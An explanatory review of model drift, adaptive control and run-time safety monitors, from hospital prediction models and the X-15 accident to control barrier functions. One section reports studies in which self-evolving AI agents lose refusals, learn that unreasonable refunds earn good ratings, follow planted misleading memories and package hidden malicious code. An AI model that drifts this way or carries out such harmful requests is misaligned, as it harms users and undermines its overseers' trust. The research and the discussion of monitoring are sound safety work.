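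Some frozen models continue to perform well. For *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate version of a model to predict intensive-care deaths on each year's data from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. Discrimination was 0.852 with the oldest data and 0.878 with the newest, and the best result, 0.881, came from 2013. Ten years made little difference on this measure, though the Perth results are a reason to want the calibration figures too. The performance of a sepsis model for intensive care fell somewhat more. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a version trained on data from 2008–2010 made about eight more mistakes per 100 patients in 2017–2019 than in 2008–2010, seven of them false alarms.

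Follow-ups of models in real hospital use are shorter. The alert system in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* was still performing steadily in September 2025, eight months after its planned evaluation ended. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model that predicts length of stay ran for six months with its predictions hidden from staff, and *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports results similar to those of the original test. The frozen model in Perth would also have looked sound for its first two years.

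The widely quoted figure that 91 percent of models degrade comes from a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets in several fields. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) warns against reading it as the share of medical tools that will fail. Degradation is a risk whose size depends on what changes and which measure the hospital monitors.

Sometimes the problem lies outside the model. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 of its own image-analysis algorithms, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of monitoring them. The weekly number of runs of one algorithm dropped to zero because the text label on a type of scan had changed and the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm, a problem that retraining would not have fixed.

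### How much of the past to use

Ma and colleagues' result reflects a general trade-off. Old data may be out of date, but an estimate based only on new data can vary widely by chance. A simple calculation shows how to balance these two risks.

Suppose a hospital wants to know the current average of some quantity and estimates it from the last w readings. Each reading has random noise with standard deviation s, and the true average moves by d from one reading to the next, always in the same direction. Averaging w readings reduces the variance from noise to s²/w. But the readings are on average about w/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about d·w/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

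E(w) = s²/w + (d·w/2)²

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative, −s²/w² + d²·w/2, to zero gives the best window:

w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best w is about 27.

| Readings used (w) | Squared error if the average moves by 0.01 per reading | Squared error if it stands still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 27 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
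| 1,000 | 25.0 | 0.001 |

With one reading, the estimate is up to date but very noisy. With 1,000, the noise is negligible, but the estimate is typically off by 5, which is five times the noise in a single reading. If the average does not move (d = 0), the second term is zero and the best window is as long as possible. A hospital that still uses a window of 27 so that it can adapt to change then has 37 times the squared error it would have with 1,000 readings.

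A frozen model resembles a long window that has stopped moving. Suppose the hospital estimated the average from 1,000 readings while the average was stable and then froze the estimate. If the average then starts to move by 0.01 per reading, the frozen estimate is more accurate than the moving window of 27 for about 23 readings. After 100 readings it is off by 1, and the error keeps growing.

The best window depends on d, which the hospital rarely knows. If the average moves eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the typical error doubles. Real drift is also uneven. Just before 2022, the Perth hospital would have had reason to choose a long window if it had averaged its drift over many quiet months.

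### Choosing well when the options change

Choosing a treatment is harder than estimating an average, because a doctor who gives one drug does not see how the patient would have done on another. Mathematicians study such choices as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, a gambler plays one of K machines and sees only what that machine pays. Regret is the expected winnings of someone who always knew the best machine, minus the gambler's expected winnings.

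Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the machines' average payouts change over time, gradually or in jumps. They limit only the total change V, which they calculate by taking the largest change in any machine's average from each round to the next and adding these up. For a fixed number of machines, the smallest regret that any strategy can guarantee in the worst case grows in proportion to

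V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Dividing the T rounds into batches of length L shows why. In each batch, one machine picked at random pays slightly more than the rest, by ε. If ε is about 1/√L, the gambler can't tell the better machine from a lucky one within a batch, and so loses about ε per round, or T/√L in total. Each new batch uses up about ε of the permitted change, so the T/L batches fit within V only if T/L^(3/2) is at most V. The shortest batch that fits has L = (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting this into T/√L gives the formula. The window calculation leads to the same powers, because its typical error grows with the cube root of d. If d is V/T, adding up that error over T rounds gives V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

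The unavoidable loss doubles if the total change in payouts, V, is eight times as large. If the number of rounds, T, is eight times as large and V stays the same, the loss quadruples, so the loss per round halves. But if V grows in proportion to T, the loss per round never shrinks. When payouts do not change, the loss grows only with the square root of T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the loss is 10,000 with V = 1 and 1,000 with unchanging payouts.

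Besbes and colleagues come close to the limit with a strategy that discards all past observations at regular intervals and starts again. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that the gambler's shortfall grows at the same rate if the strategy instead uses a sliding window or gives old observations less weight. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proved that when noise is low, the gambler needs fewer observations to assess each option but must still keep checking the neglected ones in case they have improved.

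The theorem covers every strategy that relies on past observations, including that of a committee that revises a treatment guideline once a year, so it does not imply that hospitals should let their systems learn from each patient. It does count against never updating, since the loss from a permanently fixed choice can grow in proportion to T, but it does not settle whether updating should happen during operation or offline.

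The assumptions also fit medicine poorly. They have the gambler seeing each payout before the next choice, but a surgeon may wait months for an outcome. They also require that playing a machine not alter its future payouts, but heavy use of an antibiotic breeds resistance to it. The strategy of Besbes and colleagues requires V in advance to set how often it starts again. Most importantly, regret is a sum, so benefits to later patients can offset harm to an earlier one. A strategy with low regret must keep trying options that currently look worse, which with patients is an experiment and calls for the consent and oversight of a clinical trial.

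### Detecting drift

Checks that look only at a model's inputs are the quickest, because they don't have to wait for outcomes. Cook and colleagues compare recent scans with the ones used in development, using measures such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their system also sends an alert when a new scanner model appears. Williams and colleagues trained a classifier to tell recent visits from those of the first year. If nothing had changed, it would have scored about 0.5, the level of chance. From January 2022 it scored between 0.92 and 0.99.

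Such checks can raise alarms over harmless changes, like Clalit's new test kit, and they miss concept drift if the inputs have not changed. To find out whether the predictions have become worse, a hospital has to compare them with outcomes. Davis and colleagues used an algorithm called Adwin, which keeps a window of recent prediction errors and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, which makes the method practical when d is unknown. Their version raises an alert only when errors increase, and the data left in the window are then used to correct the model.

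An increase in a rare outcome takes a long time to detect. If the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, a hospital needs about 1,600 operations before the increase amounts to two standard errors. At 100 operations a week, that takes 16 weeks, plus 30 days for the last outcomes. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) mentions models that predict death within six months, for which even the first outcomes arrive half a year late.

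In some cases, the outcomes needed to check a model never become available. If an AI system reports normal chest X-rays by itself, radiologists no longer produce the readings that would reveal its mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the system classified as normal.

### When treatment changes the outcome

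A useful clinical model leads doctors to prevent the events it predicts. Suppose it raises alerts for 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases, the records will show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, although the model is no worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect and found that a model appears worse the more harm it prevents. A hospital that relied on these figures might replace a good model.

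The same effect can hide real drift. If the model deteriorates until only 30 of its 100 alerts are justified, and doctors stop acting on them, the records will show 30 correct alerts, up from 20, and the model will appear to have improved.

The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the study of Epic's version 2, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to order them, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers think the effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

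Retraining on such records would create a feedback loop. The new model would learn that patients with certain warning signs usually recover, so it would give similar patients lower scores, and they might then miss the treatment that had made the earlier patients recover.

Hiding the model's output for a random group of patients would give an unbiased measurement, but it may deprive them of care that has become standard. Adding treatment as a model input can make the problem worse, because treated patients tend to be sicker and the model may associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much the treatment reduces risk, then use that estimate to calculate how many events would have occurred without the model. In their simulations, this recovered the model's true performance. The method requires data on everything that influences both the treatment and the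 outcome, and no test can confirm that the data include every such factor. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it cannot yet monitor a sepsis model that issues a new score every 15 minutes.

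## What can go wrong when a system learns while it operates?

Aircraft designers have the longest experience with systems that learn while they operate. The same movement of a control surface can turn an aircraft sharply in dense air and do almost nothing near the edge of space, so a controller with fixed settings may suit only part of a flight. In 1956 the US Air Force began to study controllers that adjust their own settings.

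### A controller that changes its own gain

A feedback controller measures an error, such as the difference between an aircraft's rate of roll and the rate the pilot asked for, and moves the control surfaces to reduce it. Its gain is the amount of movement per unit of error. Raising the gain makes the aircraft respond faster, but the surfaces take time to move, so a strong correction may arrive after the error has reversed and make it worse. Above a critical gain, the aircraft oscillates more and more widely.

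The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that reached six times the speed of sound and a height of 108 kilometres. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), a simple model calculated how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick, and the controller multiplied the difference between the ideal and actual rates of rotation by its gain. A gain changer circuit measured small oscillations at the frequency where instability would first appear. It raised the gain when the oscillations were weak and lowered it when they exceeded a set size. This was meant to keep the gain close to its critical value.

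This worked well on most of the 65 flights. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, and in a simulator the controller handled changes that made the aircraft unflyable without it. The controller helped most during re-entry, when it damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft. In denser air, pilots rated the two kinds of controller about equally.

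Pilots disliked losing familiar cues. Normally an aircraft's nose rises or falls when the landing gear comes down, which confirms that the lever has worked, but the MH-96 cancelled the movement. It also held the nose steady as the aircraft slowed. On landing, pilots used to pulling the stick back had to push it forward, and some set the trim nose-down beforehand so that the stick would feel more normal.

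The gain also strayed from its critical value. Electrical noise, turbulence or a sharp movement of the stick could resemble the oscillations that the gain changer was meant to detect, and it would lower the gain at a bad moment. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical controls could hide real oscillations, leaving the gain too high.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

Major Michael Adams died on 15 November 1967 when his X-15, which had an adaptive flight control system, broke up in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only loss of a crew on an aerospace vehicle with such a system.

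*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the start of the trouble to a wingtip experiment, outside the controller, that nobody had tested for the conditions of high-altitude flight. One minute after launch, the experiment's motor began to arc, and it disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight-data computer, and Adams had no reliable backup for its readings. The main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams's later control movements suggest that he read it in the wrong one. Meanwhile, the aircraft was slowly turning sideways. Ground controllers had erratic data and reports of malfunctions, but they told Adams that he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

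The adaptive system contributed to the accident at two points. At high altitude, it used its gain to decide when to fire the small rockets that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for control surfaces. Electrical noise could therefore interrupt the steering, and Adams switched to manual control of the rockets. Later, the aircraft left the spin and entered an upside-down dive. Seven seconds into the dive, the controller began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

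NASA had seen this kind of oscillation before. A large command could overload the electronics and hide the small oscillations that the gain changer relied on, so the gain changer raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when controlling one used all their available movement, the pilot lost control of the other.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the oscillations destroyed the aircraft. They think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the first malfunctions appeared. Adams was also supposed to turn off the adaptive system when he took manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillations. A fixed-gain X-15 with the same faulty experiment and instruments might also have entered the spin, but the failure in the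 dive came from how the controller adjusted itself.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight with a modern adaptive controller, and the aircraft recovered. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. Their simulation does not support so broad a conclusion, because it represented the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface and replaced the pilot, who had a confusing instrument, with an automatic program.

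### How noise can raise a gain until control fails

A controller can also become unstable without a large command or an electrical fault. One example involves an integrator, a system whose output changes at a rate equal to its input. The controller sets the input to −k times the measured error, where k is the gain. Two parts of the actuator each respond with a lag of 0.1 seconds.

At a frequency of 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 cycles per second, the integrator delays a signal by a quarter of a cycle and each lag delays it by an eighth. Together they delay it by half a cycle, so the correction pushes in the wrong direction. The integrator also divides the signal by 10, and each lag divides it by √2. A signal that goes once around the loop therefore comes back multiplied by

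k / (10 · √2 · √2) = k / 20

If k is above 20, the signal comes back larger each time and the oscillation grows.

Now suppose the designer lets the controller raise its own gain whenever there is an error e:

dk/dt = g · e²

This method assumes that a persistent error means the gain, k, is too low. With a perfect sensor, the error shrinks to zero and k stops rising. But a real sensor has noise, which can only raise k because e² is never negative. If the mean squared error stays at 0.01 and g is 1, k rises by 0.01 per second. Starting from 5, it reaches 20 after 25 minutes, and the system becomes unstable. A 12-minute test would end with k at about 12 and the system still stable. Halving the size of the noise delays the failure to 100 minutes but does not prevent it.

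*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the leading adaptive methods of the time had this weakness. The proofs that these methods were stable assumed that the designer knew how many lags the system had. Real machines always have extra lags at high frequencies and are always subject to disturbances.

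These methods adjust a parameter by multiplying the error by another signal from the loop and adding up the product over time. A disturbance that repeats regularly appears in both signals. If the error contains a·sin(ωt + φ) and the other signal contains c·sin(ωt), their product has an average of

½ · a · c · cos φ

The average is usually not zero, so the parameter keeps moving in one direction. Both a and c are proportional to the disturbance, so the time to failure varies with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, as Rohrs and colleagues found and as in the example above. In one of their simulations, the output seemed to settle into a steady, tolerable error while a parameter drifted until control failed. Even a constant disturbance was enough to cause failure. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing methods "with confidence in practical designs".

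### Dead zones, leakage and limits

Engineers responded with several changes to the learning rule. One of them, a dead zone, stops the adjustment while the error is small. In the example, the typical noise is 0.1. If k changes only when the error exceeds 0.3, normally distributed noise takes about 14 hours to raise k to 20. If the noise never exceeds 0.3, k does not drift at all. But the controller no longer learns from real errors below 0.3, and the designer has to know how large the noise can get.

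Leakage pulls the gain back towards a starting value:

dk/dt = g · e² − s · (k − 5)

With s = 0.001, k settles at 15 instead of passing 20. But k also falls when a high gain is correct, so the controller gradually loses what it has learned whenever conditions are calm. Leakage doesn't guarantee stability either, because k settles at 20 if the noise becomes 22 percent larger.

The simplest remedy is to limit k. If k can't exceed 15, noise cannot make this loop unstable. But the designer must choose the limit in advance, and adaptive control is most useful when something unexpected happens. If damage doubles both actuator lags, the critical gain falls to 10, and a limit of 15 no longer prevents instability. If a control surface loses three quarters of its effect, k must rise from 5 to 20 to restore the original response, which the limit doesn't allow.

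### NASA's later adaptive controllers

NASA continued to test adaptive control, mainly to cope with damage. In the 2000s it simulated a jammed tail surface on a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted itself in flight. With the network on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll. A pilot also adapts to an aircraft, so the pilot and the network may each be correcting for the other's last change. Later tests on an F/A-18 used simpler controllers with only one or two adjustable parameters per axis.

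Simplicity also helps with approval. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, explain that many adaptive methods are impractical for high-risk vehicles because engineers cannot analyse their stability or reconcile the analysis with established requirements. In the Space Launch System, NASA's heavy rocket, the adaptive part of the controller multiplies a conventional schedule of gains by a factor. This factor has upper and lower limits, and leakage returns it to 1 in normal flight. Like the X-15's gain changer, the adaptive part lowers the gain if it detects unwanted oscillations. NASA's engineers assessed separately whether the adaptive part added risk and whether it helped.

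### A case where a frozen network fails

Freezing a learned controller also has dangers, because its actions change the situations it meets. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) simulated a joint of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. The joint became stiffer the further it bent. A conventional controller moved it, and a small neural network learned to correct the controller's errors. The training data contained only small movements, in which the extra stiffness hardly mattered, but Lippi then had the system make large ones.

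With the network frozen, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 trials. The mean squared tracking errors below come from the other 36.

| Controller | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With network that keeps learning | 0.004 |
| With network that learns too slowly | 0.710 |
| With network that learns too fast | 19.3 |

The third network limited the size of each update. Its learning speed mattered for much the same reason that a feedback controller's gain does. Suppose a parameter's loss follows a parabola with curvature L, and each update moves the parameter by η times the slope. The distance from the best value is then multiplied by 1 − ηL. If ηL is 0.5, the distance halves with each update. If ηL is 2.5, the parameter overshoots and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. The learning rate η must therefore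 stay below 2/L, and it must also be low enough for the joint to respond to one change before the next. The average for slow learning is less informative because the spread is so large that one failed run may account for most of the average.

This is good evidence that continued learning can keep a controller from failing, but the test put the frozen network at a disadvantage because its training had included no large movements. Including them might have prevented many of the failures. A classical adaptive controller, with a simpler structure and a stability guarantee, had an error of 0.006, so most of the benefit did not require a neural network. The test also used only a single simulated joint.

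Stable learning is harder to guarantee in larger systems. In *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose continuous learning for deep networks in cars and robots, but report no experiments. They acknowledge that strict proofs usually cover only a few variables, and that complex adaptive systems often violate the condition that ensures stable learning. Rohrs and colleagues found the same condition unrealistic in 1983.

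### Forgetting

The X-15's controller adjusted one gain for each axis. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so learning about one situation can spoil its behaviour in another. Suppose a car estimates the grip of its tyres as *a* on dry roads and *a* + *b* on snow. It has learned *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.6, so its estimate for snow is 0.2. Winter tyres then raise the true grip on snow to 0.3. If the car drives only on snow, ordinary training divides the correction equally between the two parameters, giving *a* = 0.85 and *b* = −0.55. The estimate for snow is now right, but the estimate for dry roads has risen to 0.85 without any driving on dry roads, so the car may brake too late in spring.

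One remedy is to mix stored examples of dry roads into the training. This preserves the old skill, but the examples may be out of date, since the new tyres may grip dry roads differently. Another remedy is to protect the parameters that matter most for old skills, which leaves fewer free to learn new ones.

Language models can lose safety training in a similar way. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined models that write their own coding problems, solve them and train on the results. Every such model they tested became less safe, even when the training material contained nothing harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models they followed over 200 training steps. The training rewarded correct solutions but did nothing to maintain refusals of dangerous requests. An agent that had taught itself to operate a computer also stopped avoiding phishing websites.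 Extra safety training after the self-training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

### Learning from misleading data

A dirty sensor, a wrong label or a deliberate attack can corrupt what a system learns, and an accurate signal can too if it measures the wrong thing.

In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent stored its past conversations and their customer ratings. It stayed reasonably safe for the first 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour on the test questions suddenly became much worse. Frequent checks before round 50 would have given no warning of this change.

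The researchers also wrote 40 sets of memories in which a bad action had usually earned good feedback, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models, including GPT-5, repeated a bad action in more than 60 percent of cases, but never took one without the memories. Because the memories were written to mislead, the figure measures how easily the models follow such a pattern, not how often the pattern would arise in use.

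Agents can also take in harmful material from outside. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the highest refusal rate among six models was only 7 percent. Adding an instruction to check for safety beforehand raised that rate to 69 percent. The experiment had no learning stage, so learning did not cause this weakness, but learning could make it permanent.

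A system's own success can also distort its data. Suppose a thermostat holds a room at exactly 20 °C all winter. Its records show the heater's power rising and falling while the temperature stays the same, so a program that learned only from these records might conclude that the heater does nothing. (Police records have a related problem, because they depend partly on where officers patrol.)

### Exploring and staying safe

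A program that controls a heater has to let the temperature vary to learn what the heater does. The better a controller keeps a system steady, the less it learns about the system, which Lippi calls an identifiability trap. A small deliberate disturbance supplies the missing information, but it might make someone wearing an exoskeleton fall.

The conflict between learning and safety is worse when failures are rare and serious. If a manoeuvre causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts, a learner that knows about the danger only from crashes must try it about 3,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Engineers can let the system explore in a simulator, keep it close to actions already known to be safe, or add a safety monitor that overrides it. A simulator may leave out the hazard that matters. Staying close to known actions makes serious accidents less likely, but the system may never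 find a better action further away that it could need in an emergency.

### Agents that learn from memories of harmless work

An AI agent that keeps notes on past tasks retrieves the notes that seem most relevant to each new task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such an agent can go wrong by storing interactions that received good feedback and later applying them to tasks that only look similar.

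Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before the repairs, and 54.4 percent with the strategies in its instructions. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25 percent.

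In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to agents that had collected notes from harmless tasks. Longer instructions can themselves change a model's behaviour, so in a control condition the researchers replaced the notes with extra description of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web-browsing requests that the agents carried out.

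| Model | Without notes | With notes | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The notes therefore caused most of the increase. They contained instructions for completing tasks but little about when to decline one. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

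A difference as small as Claude's could be due to chance, but the pattern was consistent. In another experiment, the researchers collected the notes beforehand and froze them. They tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests, and the agents became less safe in all 21 comparisons, by 2 to 14 percentage points. These models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may resist better, but the direction of the effect is still a reason to test an agent together with its memory. If the memory is frozen, a developer can do this once before release. When the agents kept adding notes during use, safety fell early and did not recover, and in a run of more than 800 steps it kept falling.

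*MemEvoBench* (2026) found that agents carried out far fewer harmful requests once the researchers removed the agents' accumulated memory. Clearing the memory is therefore a practical way to undo the damage, but the agent also loses anything useful it has learned. The usual tests of memory do not show whether clearing it is necessary, because they measure whether the agent remembers and performs better. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that such evidence of capability does not show that an agent is safe.

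Milder remedies have only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, it refused 66.9 percent of harmful requests, up from 54.4 but far below the original 99.4. Zhao and colleagues added notes about harmful requests that the agent had refused. These notes largely stopped the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too readily.

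## Can a simple safety monitor contain a learning controller?

Dead zones, leakage and extra safety training are all meant to make the learning itself safe. In aircraft, cars and robots, engineers can also leave the learning controller unchanged and add a safety monitor, a simple, checked component that overrides the controller near a safety limit. They call this run-time assurance because the protection works while the machine is running.

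### The Simplex design

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software during operation. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. It may be a neural network that keeps learning.
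- The safe controller is simple enough to verify, and may do little more than stop the machine or hold it steady.
- The monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

Many times a second, the monitor reads the sensors and calculates whether the safe controller could still prevent an accident if it took over at the next check. If so, the advanced controller stays in control; otherwise, the monitor switches to the safe controller and can switch back once there is enough safety margin again.

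Engineers then only have to prove that the monitor switches in time and that the safe controller can keep the system safe after the switch. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so that controller can change as often as every second. This avoids the difficulty the FAA described, of having to assess every function a learning system might learn.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours pairing components that work in different ways, because two copies of a learned controller tend to fail in the same cases.

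### Why the monitor has to act early

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 · 5) = 40 metres

If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must act at least 50 metres from the obstacle. A monitor designed without allowing for the delay would act at 40 metres, leaving only 30 metres for braking, and the car would hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

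Even 50 metres is too late if the learned controller accelerates during the half-second delay. At 3 m/s², the car would need about 57 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to intervene while nothing appears to be wrong. A car 30 metres from a wall at this speed has not hit anything, but braking can no longer stop it in time.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. A control barrier function restricts the learned controller gradually instead. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. They then allow only actions for which

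dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, h is zero and may not fall at all. If h starts at h(0) and always obeys the condition, it stays at or above h(0) · e^(−αt), which is never negative, so a machine that starts in a safe state remains in one.

For the car, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Leaving out the braking delay, this is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle. If the car accelerates at u, then d falls at the rate v and v rises at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − v·u/b. Substituting this into the condition gives

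u ≤ b · (α · h / v − 1)

The table shows the result at 20 metres per second with α = 0.5, when the learned controller asks to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | What the car does (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The car always takes the permitted action nearest to the one requested. If the learned controller had asked to brake at 3 m/s² from 60 metres, the barrier would have changed nothing. With α = 1, the car could hold its speed until 60 metres but would then have to brake harder.

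When a machine has several controls, each action is a point u in a space with one dimension per control. If the controls affect the motion linearly, the condition permits all actions on one side of a flat boundary. The computer chooses the permitted u that minimises ‖u − u_requested‖, which moves a forbidden request to the nearest point on the boundary.

Shielding applies a similar idea to systems that choose from a list of actions. Engineers write a rule about events over time, such as "the lift never moves with its doors open". A program then works out which actions could make a violation unavoidable, and the shield blocks or replaces them as the system runs.

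### A barrier on a fighter jet

The X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, may be the largest machine on which anyone has flown a barrier function. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) believe that their test, reported in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, was the first of its kind on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The system, called Guardrails, repeatedly predicted what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately, and took the smallest margin to any limit along the way as h. It then blended the pilot's command with the backup command:

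command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to matter. When βh is 3, the pilot's command has 95 percent of the weight. At 0.7 the two have about equal weight, and at zero the backup has full control.

In September 2024 the team flew 14 tests on five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and within its permitted airspace. It did exceed the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the simplified model.

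Guardrails had other imperfections. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene rather far above the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. A monitor enforces only the limits its designers thought to include, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent the loss of speed.

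A pilot trying to defeat the system is a demanding test, but a learned controller might make mistakes that no pilot would try. There were also only fourteen tests, and Singletary heads a company that develops such safety software. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a barrier supervised a neural network on the X-62 only in simulation, and the researchers had to tune the barrier to prevent violations on a more realistic model of the aircraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues used real drones to test neural networks under a monitor that limited the drones' position and speed.

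### How overrides affect learning

A monitor can make it harder for the controller to learn. Suppose the controller proposes to accelerate at 1, 2 or 3 m/s², and the monitor brakes each time. All three proposals have the same result, so the controller gets no information about which was least bad.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The safe controller kept the cart at the centre of its track, while the learning controller's task was to move it 10 or 20 centimetres away. With abrupt switching, overrides became less frequent for about 20,000 steps, then stopped declining, and learning stalled.

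Their remedy, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers much as Guardrails does, but it also learns how early to start blending. At the safety limit, the safe controller still takes over completely. The table shows average scores and numbers of safety violations over five runs of each simulated task. Higher (or less negative) scores are better.

| Task | Learning without protection | Simplex switching | AutoSafe |
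|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 479 (74 violations) | 385 (0) | 478 (0) |
| Controlling blood glucose | −155 (24) | −124 (0) | −131 (0) |
| Flying a drone to a target | 0.6 (2,437) | 18 (50) | 741 (0) |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 602 (1,896) | 1,881 (0.2) | 2,015 (0) |

Blending made a large difference only for the drone. Simplex did slightly better on glucose, and the gap for the four-legged robot was small compared with the variation between runs. On that robot, a control barrier function resulted in about 17,500 violations, far more than with no protection. In theory, a barrier with an accurate model prevents every violation, so the model or the way the researchers applied it presumably did not suit the robot.

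Cao and colleagues also trained a real cart and pole three times. The controller improved while relying less and less on the safe controller.

### A barrier that learns

The barrier's model can also learn. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) flew a 38-gram drone in a figure of eight around two obstacles while fans blew air across its path at 7.6 metres per second. The drone had to stay at least a metre from the centre of each obstacle. A small neural network learned how the wind was pushing the drone.

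Because the network's predictions could be wrong, the system compared about a second's worth of recent predictions with what had happened. It found a margin that covered 90 percent of the errors and planned for the worst disturbance within that margin. As the predictions improved, the margin shrank and the drone could fly closer to the obstacles.

| Barrier | Time inside the one-metre limit | Average distance from the limit |
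|---|---|---|
| Cautious, without a learned model | 0.06% | 27 cm |
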